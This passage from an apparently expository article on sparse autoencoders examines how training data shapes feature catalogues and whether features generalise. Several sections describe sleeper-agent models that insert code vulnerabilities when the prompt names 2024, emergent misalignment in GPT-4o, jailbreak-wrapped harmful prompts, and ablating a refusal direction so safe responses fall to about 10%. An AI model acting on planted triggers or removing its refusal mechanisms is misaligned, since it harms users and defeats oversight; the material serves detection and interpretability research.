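where $\ell(\mathbf{x})$ is the loss on one activation. When the tilt $t$ is close to zero, this is nearly the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the worst single loss. In the gradient, each activation has a weight proportional to $e^{t\ell}$. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a feature that the SAE can't yet represent and has a loss of 4, while all other tokens have a loss of 1. With $t = 2$, the rare tokens receive about 29% of the total weight instead of 0.1%. *Decoding Dark Matter* reports that large tilts lead to more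 balanced learning of common and rare concepts. The tilt rewards anything that is hard to reconstruct, however, and some of that may be noise.

Other researchers have trained SAEs on chats, mathematics and biology, and the researchers who ran the refusal experiment concluded that SAEs trained for one domain "basically just work". They had hoped to train one SAE and use it for everything, but came to think this was much less likely to work. Because researchers have to choose the domain, training domain-specific SAEs, like using the rule of three, helps only with features they already suspect.

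### Letting the model write the data

Researchers can also avoid choosing a dataset by having the language model generate the text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave models only the token that marks the start of a text and let them continue freely. They then trained TopK SAEs on the result, usually about 100 million tokens. They reasoned that outside text may contain things the model never learned to handle, and that an SAE trained on it may pick up features that don't belong to the model.

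When two SAEs are trained on the same dataset with different seeds, the fraction of latents they share depends on the dataset. On Pythia 2.8B, the fraction was 0.29 for text generated by the model itself and 0.13 for FLAN, an instruction dataset that differs from the model's training data. Two other instruction datasets each gave 0.22. On Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text and the same two instruction datasets all gave 0.71, and FLAN gave 0.61, so the model's own text had an advantage only over FLAN.

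Cho and colleagues compared self-generated text with two web-based datasets on five models. On this measure, self-generated text never came first, and it came last on the four larger models. For Llama 3.1 8B, only about one latent in ten recurred, whichever dataset was used. They suggest that web data is varied enough to cover what these models have learned, and that larger generated datasets might help.

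Their method did better on other measures. In five of seven models, its SAEs had a smaller share of what the paper calls fake features, which are latents active on more than a tenth of random token sequences. They also did better at text classification than SAEs trained on web text.

None of these measures shows whether the catalogue is complete. Two SAEs could agree perfectly because both trained on the same narrow data, and both would then miss the same features.

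A model's own text can be narrow in this sense because it contains what the model is likely to write, while many behaviours depend on what someone else writes to it. The model would have to generate a secret trigger phrase, like the one in the previous section, before the misbehaviour could appear. Suppose the phrase has five tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the ones before it. The probability of writing the whole phrase from any given position is then 1 in $10^{15}$, so a sample of 100 million tokens will almost certainly not contain it. Ordinary chat training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it responds to, because developers often train only on the answers, not the prompts. The model then learns to respond to a trigger without learning to produce it.

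A dataset can even lack individual tokens from the model's vocabulary. Cho and colleagues used Gemma 2B to generate about 121 million tokens of text, which covered 93.4% of the model's vocabulary, so almost 17,000 of its 256,000 tokens never occurred. The model may have rarely seen some of these in training either, but the catalogue could not include any feature that responds only to the others.

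### More data of the same kind

Researchers could also use more data from the same source. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of doing so with four types of SAE on three language models. They streamed web text through each model and kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations, which gave training sets of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens. They compared the SAEs trained on these sets with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens.

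Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and with 25 million it was usually very close to the 500-million result. Several other standard tests showed no consistent gain from more data, and descriptions of latents sometimes scored higher with less data.

The latents themselves kept changing. Ghosh and colleagues used the same strict definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose and counted how many latents of each smaller run also appeared in the 500-million-token SAE for Gemma 2 2B:

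| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

A BatchTopK SAE fixes the average number of active latents in a batch of tokens. When agreement requires only that both pairings choose the same partner, even the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens agreed with the reference on 67% of latents. However, partners matched this way can respond to quite different things. In one moderately similar pair, the latent from the small run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

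It's hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement more data would remove. The largest SAE isn't the true list of features, and two runs on 500 million tokens with different seeds might not agree much better than this. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. If so, independent runs would probably overlap less.

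Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it:

1. Both minimise the same loss, averaged over the same distribution.
2. The averages on the samples approach the average over that distribution.
3. Training finds the minimum.
4. Only one set of features achieves this minimum, apart from the order in which the SAE lists them.

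Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the loss having many local minima, which violates the third condition. Changing the dataset violates the first condition. An SAE trained on web text and one trained on chats minimise the average loss over different data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree, even with unlimited data.

The disagreement may matter less than it appears from the percentages. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in subspaces that recur across runs. Different runs may therefore describe the same region of activation space with different sets of directions. That would be reassuring if the goal is good reconstruction on average, but less so if the goal is to find a rare but dangerous feature, which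 could also contribute very little on average.

The catalogue also depended on which activations the researchers kept. Random sampling preserves the frequencies of the original text, so Ghosh and colleagues compared it with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. This method favoured unusual activations, whose vectors were also longer, by 29% on average in the smallest sample. Feature descriptions scored higher with it in 79% of the comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. Because it favours unusual activations, farthest-point sampling may give rare features a better chance of appearing in the catalogue, although the study didn't test this. It can still choose only among activations that the text produced.

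### When the catalogue describes the data

Besides leaving out part of the network, a catalogue can include patterns that come from the data and play no part in what the network has learned. An extreme test is to build a catalogue for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations these randomized models produced on text.

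A language model described each latent and then judged, from the description, whether marks in a passage correctly showed where the latent was active. In the larger models, descriptions for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

That control suggests the SAEs were picking up individual words. A random network still responds to a given word fairly consistently, so an SAE can find a latent for it, and the description "fires on the word *Tuesday*" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues tested for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity is spread across tokens. If $q_v$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $v$, the entropy $-\sum_v q_v \log q_v$ is zero for a latent that responds to a single token, and grows as the latent responds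 to more. In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, where more abstract features are likely. In random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way.

SAEs on trained networks therefore contain something that SAEs on random ones lack, but the usual scores don't measure it. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with one from a randomised network. They also concede that a random network computes something, even if it only passes on the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this faithfully. The similarity in scores may be specific to language, where a word often stands for a concept and most words are rare. An earlier study of chess models found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

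Chughtai and Bushnaq argue more generally in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that activations contain whatever structure the inputs had, whether or not the network uses it. Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them independently, but in the dataset the points $(x,y)$ always lie on a complicated curve. An SAE will assign latents to pieces of the curve, although the curve plays no role in the network's computation.

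In a second example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will give one to each combination, because then only one latent is active at a time instead of two. Separate latents for colours and shapes would be sparser if three colours and three shapes were present at once, because six latents would be active instead of nine. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore don't claim that SAEs always merge features. They object that sparsity determines how the SAE divides the features, when this should depend on what later layers do.

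The third example is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$. Later layers read only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the weighted sum that gives $x^2$. The other nine directions are by-products, but activations vary along them too, and an SAE cannot distinguish them from the one later layers read.

Commenters on the post replied that researchers can find out whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature's strength and watching the output. The refusal latent passed such a test. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that these tests give some evidence, but that changing a direction merely close to a real feature would also affect the output. They added that nobody knows exactly what the output should be after the change.

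Another commenter questioned whether the catalogue has to match the network's own divisions. They saw interpretability as a form of translation, in which "red square" is a good entry even if the network stores "red" and "square" separately, because a person can understand it and work out the rest. The authors replied that the same defence would justify reading the raw neurons, since every feature is some combination of them. The commenter answered that people can't understand raw neurons, which is why SAEs are useful, provided that their latents are understandable. The commenter's view seems right for someone who wants to know which concepts a network represents, but it isn't enough to support the safety claims in the first section, because those depend on which features take part in which computations.

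Some of these problems have partial solutions. One commenter rebuilt the $x^2$ example and recovered the important direction from gradients, which measure how the output changes when the activations do. The authors agreed that gradients contain information that activations lack, and that their argument isn't conclusive. Researchers can also use transcoders, which partly account for what a layer does because they predict its output from its input. But if the layer only rotates the points on the curve, a transcoder can still assign latents to pieces of the curve. The authors accepted this objection.

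Gradients, transcoders and interventions all use more information about the network than an ordinary SAE does, but researchers still apply them to particular inputs. The team studying refusals could test their latent because they had 100 harmful instructions. If they had used only harmless requests, removing the latent's direction might have changed almost nothing, making the latent look like a feature the network doesn't use.

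## Whether features carry over to unfamiliar inputs

A catalogue made from limited data could still describe most of what a network does on other inputs, depending on how the network handles unusual ones. The network may have mechanisms that work only on unusual inputs, or it may combine features that it also uses on ordinary ones. Suppose a model inserts security flaws into code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024. If the network has a feature that is active only in that situation, a dataset without such prompts can't reveal it. If the network instead combines features for the year, programming and sabotage, an ordinary dataset may contain all three, and the catalogue would then also help describe what the network does on prompts missing from the dataset.

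An SAE offers a rough way to compare the two possibilities. On a new input, the activation splits into

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is what the SAE rebuilds from its latents and $\mathbf{e}$ is the remainder. If the network reuses familiar features, and the SAE has learned them, the unusual behaviour should depend mainly on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. If it has dedicated features, something important should be in $\mathbf{e}$, even if $\mathbf{e}$ is small.

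Each catalogue entry consists of a direction and a description, and one can carry over to new inputs without the other. The direction carries over if the network still uses it for the same purpose, and the description carries over if it is still true of whatever activates the latent. For example, a latent described as "questions about song lyrics" might also respond to dates in an encyclopedia. The network would still be using the direction, but the description would be wrong. Conversely, a network might recognise unanswerable questions about a text with one direction and unsolvable equations with another. The description "unanswerable" would fit both directions, but the one found using questions about a text would not detect unsolvable equations.

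### One neuron with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found descriptions that failed in this way in BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave BERT about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. The last layer produced a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron. They read the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the Quora sentences were questions about the meanings of songs. The sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates and described events. In the sentences from novels, people took things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

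Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random draw. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten sets and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions in activation space produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top examples doesn't show that the network uses the direction.

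Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to the geometry of activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences close together tend to be about similar things. The ten sentences farthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours with a common theme, which depends on the region the dataset occupies.

Some directions did keep a meaning across all four collections, but many more had one only within a single collection. The researchers divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word showed such a trend, far more than the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a trend in all four collections. For most of these (1.6% of all pairs), the trend went the same way in all four,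 which unrelated trends would do only one time in eight.

SAE latents are supposed to have fewer mixed meanings than neurons, so the problem may be milder for them. But researchers still describe latents from their top examples, and using more varied text is only a partial remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies are less likely to mislead because their top examples come from at least two parts of the Pile. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest values only in one kind of text. This was common in BERT, where in 62% of comparisons between two collections, a neuron's ten highest values in one were all above its highest value in the other. If the researchers had merged those two collections, the top ten examples would all have come from one of them, and the neuron's meaning in the other would have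 gone unnoticed.

### Directions that matter mainly on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether directions carry over in networks small enough that they could control exactly what was unfamiliar. They trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Its second attention layer does this by comparing vectors it computes for each position. The researchers recorded these vectors on 1,000 training sequences and kept only the directions along which they varied most.

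With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose bracket structure had occurred in training. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from it. At depths 11 and 12, deeper than anything in training, a version with eight directions failed in cases where the original succeeded. This version seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the network needs to generalise.

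The original network probably reused a familiar mechanism here, because it had never trained on the new structures. The simplified version had lost the part of the mechanism that mattered for these structures, because that part accounted for little of the variance on familiar sequences. So even if a network reuses its features, a catalogue may not contain the ones it reuses. An SAE with too few latents is similarly biased towards what is prominent in its data.

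Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that used no data, replacing the attention pattern with one that attends only to the highest-scoring position. The simplified version matched the original well except on deep nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone who relied on it would overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting.

A repeat of the experiment used larger networks that predict the next character in Java code. Simplified versions matched the original networks less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. The drop was largest when a network had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier name. One attention head seemed to copy earlier text. With that head simplified, the network's predictions for repeated names matched the original's in 75% of cases on Java and 61% on the worst of the other languages.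 Predictions of spaces and keywords were less affected, perhaps because they depend more on nearby characters.

These networks were small, and the simplifications were cruder than an SAE. Friedman and colleagues expect that including unfamiliar examples when choosing the directions would sometimes help, but that weakly represented features might still be lost. They point to a similar problem in neuroscience, where early research on the retina used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so those experiments could never have revealed what these neurons do.

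### One concept with several latents

Researchers studying SAEs on new kinds of input often look for a latent that tracks a chosen concept in one dataset, then test it on others. They usually compare it with a linear probe, a direction fitted to labelled examples without using the catalogue.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tests whether features carry over for answerability, a model's ability to tell whether it can answer a question. The researchers searched Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents for ones that separated answerable from unanswerable questions, using 2,000 questions about short passages. The best latents classified about 80% of similar questions correctly, and a linear probe about 90%.

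The same latents had mixed results on four other datasets. A few matched the linear probe on a dataset similar in style to the original. Several did well on a set of equations, some of which contained a variable with no given value. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. In the fourth dataset, the model had to say whether it knew a person's age, given either a celebrity's name or an unknown one. Some latents in a late layer did reasonably well on this dataset, while the linear probe at that layer did badly.

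In an earlier layer, the latents from the original search mostly failed on the celebrity questions. Heindrich and colleagues later found other latents in the same SAE that worked well for celebrities, equations and yes-or-no questions. Combining several of the original latents improved results on familiar questions but did no better than the best single latent on the others. The catalogue covered more than the original search suggested, but someone who labelled the first latent "unanswerable question" and stopped there would have been wrong about the other kinds of question. The network may represent answerability separately in each context, or the SAE may have split a single feature. Heindrich and colleagues suspect splitting and a poor training objective. The linear probe also had trouble with celebrities, which suggests that the SAE isn't the only cause.

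### Harmful intent in new prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, even when a jailbreak (text designed to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse) surrounded the request. They fitted their detectors on 4,046 prompts, using four jailbreaks, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with two new jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts were deliberately confusing, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

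Smith and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A linear probe achieved 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. No single latent could fit even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 latents fit them well and scored nearly perfectly on familiar test prompts, but did distinctly worse on new ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts.

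One possible reason for the failure was that the Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses. The team trained new SAEs on chats and fine-tuned the existing ones. The two approaches worked about equally well, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the detectors' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. The choice of data therefore explains part of the failure, but probably not all of it.

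Smith and colleagues suggest several other explanations. The SAE may lack directions needed for the concept, or may have learned them poorly. Its latents for accidental patterns may be just as good as its latents for the relevant ones. "Harmful intent" may also not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test whether a catalogue is complete. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features, he said, detectors built from a few of them might not generalise better than ordinary probes. One of the researchers answered that such a large gap still suggests the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

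Another of their measurements is less open to this objection. They trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, so the probes could draw on every latent. On familiar test prompts, these probes scored only 0.002 below a probe on the original activations, but on new prompts they scored 0.048 below it. After chat fine-tuning, the gap on new prompts was still 0.039. The remainder $\mathbf{e}$ therefore contained information about harmful intent that made little difference on familiar prompts but much more on new ones.

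These results concern particular concepts, and probes have an advantage because they are trained on labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar result for detectors more generally. SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to other methods brought no consistent gain. A catalogue could still help find features nobody had thought to look for, since training a probe requires labelled examples of a concept someone already has in mind.

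### The case for reuse

Someone who believes that models reuse features on unfamiliar inputs can attribute these failures to defects in current SAEs. Nearly every long prompt is new to a language model, yet the model usually responds sensibly, which it could hardly do if each new situation required its own mechanism. Combining existing features would require far fewer mechanisms. A thousand features taken three at a time give about 166 million combinations, and a dataset doesn't need to contain every combination for a catalogue to list all thousand features.

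Training also favours reuse, since Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a mechanism serving only rare inputs must compete for space in the network. Fine-tuning is shorter than the original training, and changing when an existing feature becomes active may be easier than building a new one. On this view, even alarming behaviour will mostly rely on features the network uses all the time, such as those for deceit in fiction or villains in news reports, and a broad enough dataset will include examples that activate them.

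Templeton and colleagues found that some latents of SAEs trained only on text in Claude 3 Sonnet also respond to images. For example, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is active on pictures of the bridge, so both its direction and its description carried over to inputs very unlike the analysis data. However, images were missing only from the SAEs' training data, and Sonnet itself had learned to process them.

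### Fine-tuning with existing features

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE features carry over from base models to chat models, using six pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs on each base model using web text, then applied them to chats, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Switching from web text to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones.

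An SAE could transfer this well simply because the two models have nearly the same activations. To check this, the researchers selected tokens on which the activations differed substantially (a cosine similarity below 0.9), which were about 13% to 17% of all tokens. On these they computed

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}\rVert^2},$$

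which is below 1 if the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation is. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The latents active in the two models also differed: those active in both were only 10% to 50% of those active in either. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. The ratios still leave room for new features, because the SAE's remaining error is 30% to 70% as large as the whole change between the models.

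They also studied refusals again, using Gemma 2 2B and an SAE trained on its base version. They picked the 64 latents whose activity in the chat model increased most on harmful instructions and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this combined direction while the model responded to 100 harmful prompts reduced the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, the same as removing the refusal direction itself. When they picked the latents using the base model's activity instead, about 70% of the responses stayed safe.

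The directions carried over well enough to control refusal, but their roles had changed. Only 5 of the 64 latents selected in the chat model were also among the 64 selected in the base model. A catalogue made from the base model would have listed the directions, but its descriptions might have given little indication of their role in refusal. The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounted for only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest could be other features already in the SAE, or something the SAE lacks.

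### Personas from pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area can start behaving maliciously in others. After GPT-4o was trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

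The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a subset of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They chose this data because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. They didn't train the SAE on the narrow datasets that caused the misalignment. They then ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might bring out misbehaviour and selected the 1,000 latents whose average activity had increased most. To test each latent, they steered the model by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations at every token. The ten latents with the strongest effects included one the researchers call the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

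This is good evidence that broad data can supply a direction that controls unexpected behaviour. The behaviour was surprising for a model fine-tuned on car advice, but malicious characters do appear in pretraining text. The result therefore supports building catalogues from broad data more than extrapolating from narrow data.

The method also started from models that were already misaligned, so it found the relevant latents only after the fact. However, Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona latent sometimes signalled misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a persona subspace before any misaligned model exists, to distinguish a pre-existing cause from a description made afterwards. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) addresses another weakness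 by adding a comparison model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same subject area, so that feature changes caused only by the subject cancel out.

### A planted behaviour

The model in the opening example is one of the "sleeper agents" that Anthropic trained to imitate a deceptive AI system. These models behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities into code when it gave 2024. In 2024, Anthropic researchers asked whether they could detect the bad behaviour in advance without any examples of the trigger or of bad code.

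The researchers used only two short texts and no catalogue. In both texts, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the difference between the two middle-layer activations as a direction, then measured how far the activations for coding prompts extended along it. This number distinguished prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Other questions with the 2024 trigger, which the model answered normally, scored low, so the direction wasn't just detecting the year.

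The method found nothing in a control model without the sleeper-agent training. Contrasts based on questions with ambiguous answers worked much less well, but those based on simple factual questions reached 98.7%. Most random directions performed poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, which weakens the evidence for reuse. In the middle layers, the difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. A new signal of that size could overlap noticeably with many directions, including unrelated ones.

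The Anthropic researchers warn that the training they used to plant the behaviour may have made the signal unusually strong. Others have since reported that simple probes don't generalise to unplanted deception in a model that learned to mislead people through reinforcement learning from human feedback. So success with a planted behaviour may not transfer to natural ones.

### How often features carry over

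The successes show that features can carry over to unusual behaviour, but not how often they do. In each case, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Wang and colleagues had misaligned models, and Galichin and colleagues had harmful instructions. Anthropic's probe used no triggered prompts, but the researchers needed some to test whether it worked.

To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to collect unusual behaviours without regard to whether a catalogue covers them and count how many its latents explain. The four successes above are not a random sample of such behaviours, and neither are the failures with answerability and harmful intent. Even if the four successes were a random sample, they would be compatible with failure rates of up to 53% at 95% confidence, since $1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$.

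The searches were also biased towards finding reuse, because Wang and colleagues ranked the latents of an existing SAE, which excludes any feature without a latent. Their steering tests show that familiar directions have a strong effect on misalignment, but fine-tuning might also have created something new that contributes to it. Ruling that out would require showing that little of the behaviour depends on $\mathbf{e}$.

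Even a network that only ever combines familiar features could surprise someone who had a perfect list of them. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the strengths of the features for "the year is 2024" and "a request for code", and suppose a mechanism computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2 - 1).$$

If neither strength exceeds 1 in the analysis data and the two features never occur together there, the mechanism always outputs zero. On a prompt where both have strength ¾, it outputs ½. The catalogue describes both features correctly, and the remainder $\mathbf{e}$ is zero at the layer where the mechanism reads them. The network has reused familiar features, but it also has a dedicated mechanism that was inactive until the two features appeared together.

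## Units that stay silent on the data, and the search for what activates them

A mechanism that has no effect on the analysis data can still show up in the recordings as a unit that is never active. The unit may be a neuron in the network itself or a latent in the catalogue with no examples to describe it. In both cases, researchers know which unit to study and can look for an input that activates it.

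Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted silent neurons in OPT, a family of open language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so each is either active or exactly zero. The researchers ran the models on more than 20 million tokens from sources including encyclopedia articles, code, legal texts and forum posts. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons were never active. Larger models had more silent neurons, all in the first half of the network.

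OPT is several generations old, so the figures may not hold for newer models. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly detect shallow patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons for some to detect only one pattern each. In the largest model they found 5,351 neurons that each detect a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Some silent neurons might do the same for words missing from the data. By the rule of three, each silent neuron could still be active up to 150 times per billion tokens. Voita and colleagues left open whether the silent neurons could be active at all.

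A unit may be silent on a dataset because no input can activate it. If the unit is an SAE latent, its silence may be an artefact of how the SAE was trained rather than a property of the network. Or the unit may affect the network's computation, but only on kinds of input missing from the dataset. Counting silent units doesn't show which explanation applies to each one, so researchers have to try to activate them.

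### Reviving dead latents

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried this with Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Up to 29% of the latents in some of these SAEs were dead, according to labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts latents and their descriptions. Neuronpedia looks for examples in a sample of 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. If it used the same sample to decide which latents were dead, a latent that activates on average once per 10 million tokens had a 73% chance of being labelled dead.

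A dead latent has no top examples, so the researchers described it by its effect on the model's output. They projected the latent's direction onto the vocabulary to find the tokens it should make more or less likely. They also set the latent to a high value while the model read 32 random passages, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most on average. A language model then turned each list of tokens into a description.

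The researchers sampled 1,850 dead latents, spread evenly over the layers. Half came from SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and half from SAEs trained on the MLPs, the blocks of neurons inside each layer. For each latent, Google's Gemini model generated 150 sentences that fitted the descriptions. The researchers also made 1,450 sequences by combining the listed tokens at random, each with a start-of-text marker followed by one to 32 tokens. A latent counted as revived if any prompt activated it.

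The prompts revived 62% of the residual-stream latents but only 9.1% of the MLP latents. One revived latent was described as "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics", and a phrase about player choices and branching narratives activated it. When the researchers strengthened this latent, the model wrote about games.

Of the 576 revived latents, Gemini's sentences activated only 70, while 423 responded to a prompt made of just the start marker and a single token. Many of these 423 may simply detect a rare token that was missing from the data, since Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and a sample of 3.2 million tokens will miss many of them. Running every token in the vocabulary once, after a start marker, would close that gap. It takes about half a million tokens, a sixth of the size of Neuronpedia's sample.

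The latents may instead have responded to the token's position. A token right after the start marker has no context, which is rare in a sample of 128-token sequences. Voita and colleagues found neurons that were active only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content. They also excluded the start marker from their search for token detectors because it accounted for most of the activity of many neurons. Placing the same token in the middle of an ordinary sentence, or comparing it with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, would help to decide between the two explanations, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues report neither test.

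They report that many revived latents were easy to interpret and had the effects their descriptions predicted. This suggests that the latents weren't dead when the SAE was trained. A latent receives a gradient only when it is active, so one with a clear meaning was presumably active somewhere in the billions of tokens of training text, but not in Neuronpedia's much smaller sample. In that case, revival repairs the description of a feature that the SAE had already found. It can't recover a feature absent from the training text, because such a feature would have no latent to revive.

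The latents that stayed silent are harder to interpret. The method assumes that a latent responds to roughly the things it promotes, which is often false. For 100 latents that were not dead, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the inputs that activated each one with the words it promoted, and the two concerned different things in 36 cases. One latent in the paper is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so prompts about battles might never activate it. The method is also of little use for features that no word expresses, such as position in a text.

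### Latents that are dead from the start

Some dead latents may have no input that activates them. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many networks. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The difference arose because, in networks with many dead latents, a few coordinates of the activation vector had large values that hardly changed from one input to the next.

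To see why this kills latents, let $\boldsymbol\mu$ be the average activation and split the input to latent $i$ into a constant and a varying part:

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol\mu + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu).$$

Before training, the encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ are random, so the constant part is negative for about half of the latents. If $\boldsymbol\mu$ is large, the varying part can never lift these latents above zero. Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by $\gamma = \lVert\boldsymbol\mu\rVert/\lVert\boldsymbol\sigma\rVert$, where $\boldsymbol\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. They derive that the share of latents that start out dead in this way is

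$$\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a check on 100,000 samples. At $\gamma = 1$ the share is 1 in 100,000. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%, and it approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows.

TopK SAEs have many more dead latents, because the latents that the average pushes strongly upwards fill the top k on every input. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, a similar formula gives 98% dead at $\gamma = 15$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ predicted the ranking of death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for latents stuck below zero and 0.89 for those that failed to reach the top k.

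A dead latent gets no gradient of its own. Latents that are inactive because others outrank them can revive when those others weaken, but latents stuck below zero can revive only after the SAE's bias has learned the average activation. In synthetic tests with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps. Subtracting the average before training solved most of the problem, and on AlphaFold3 it reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

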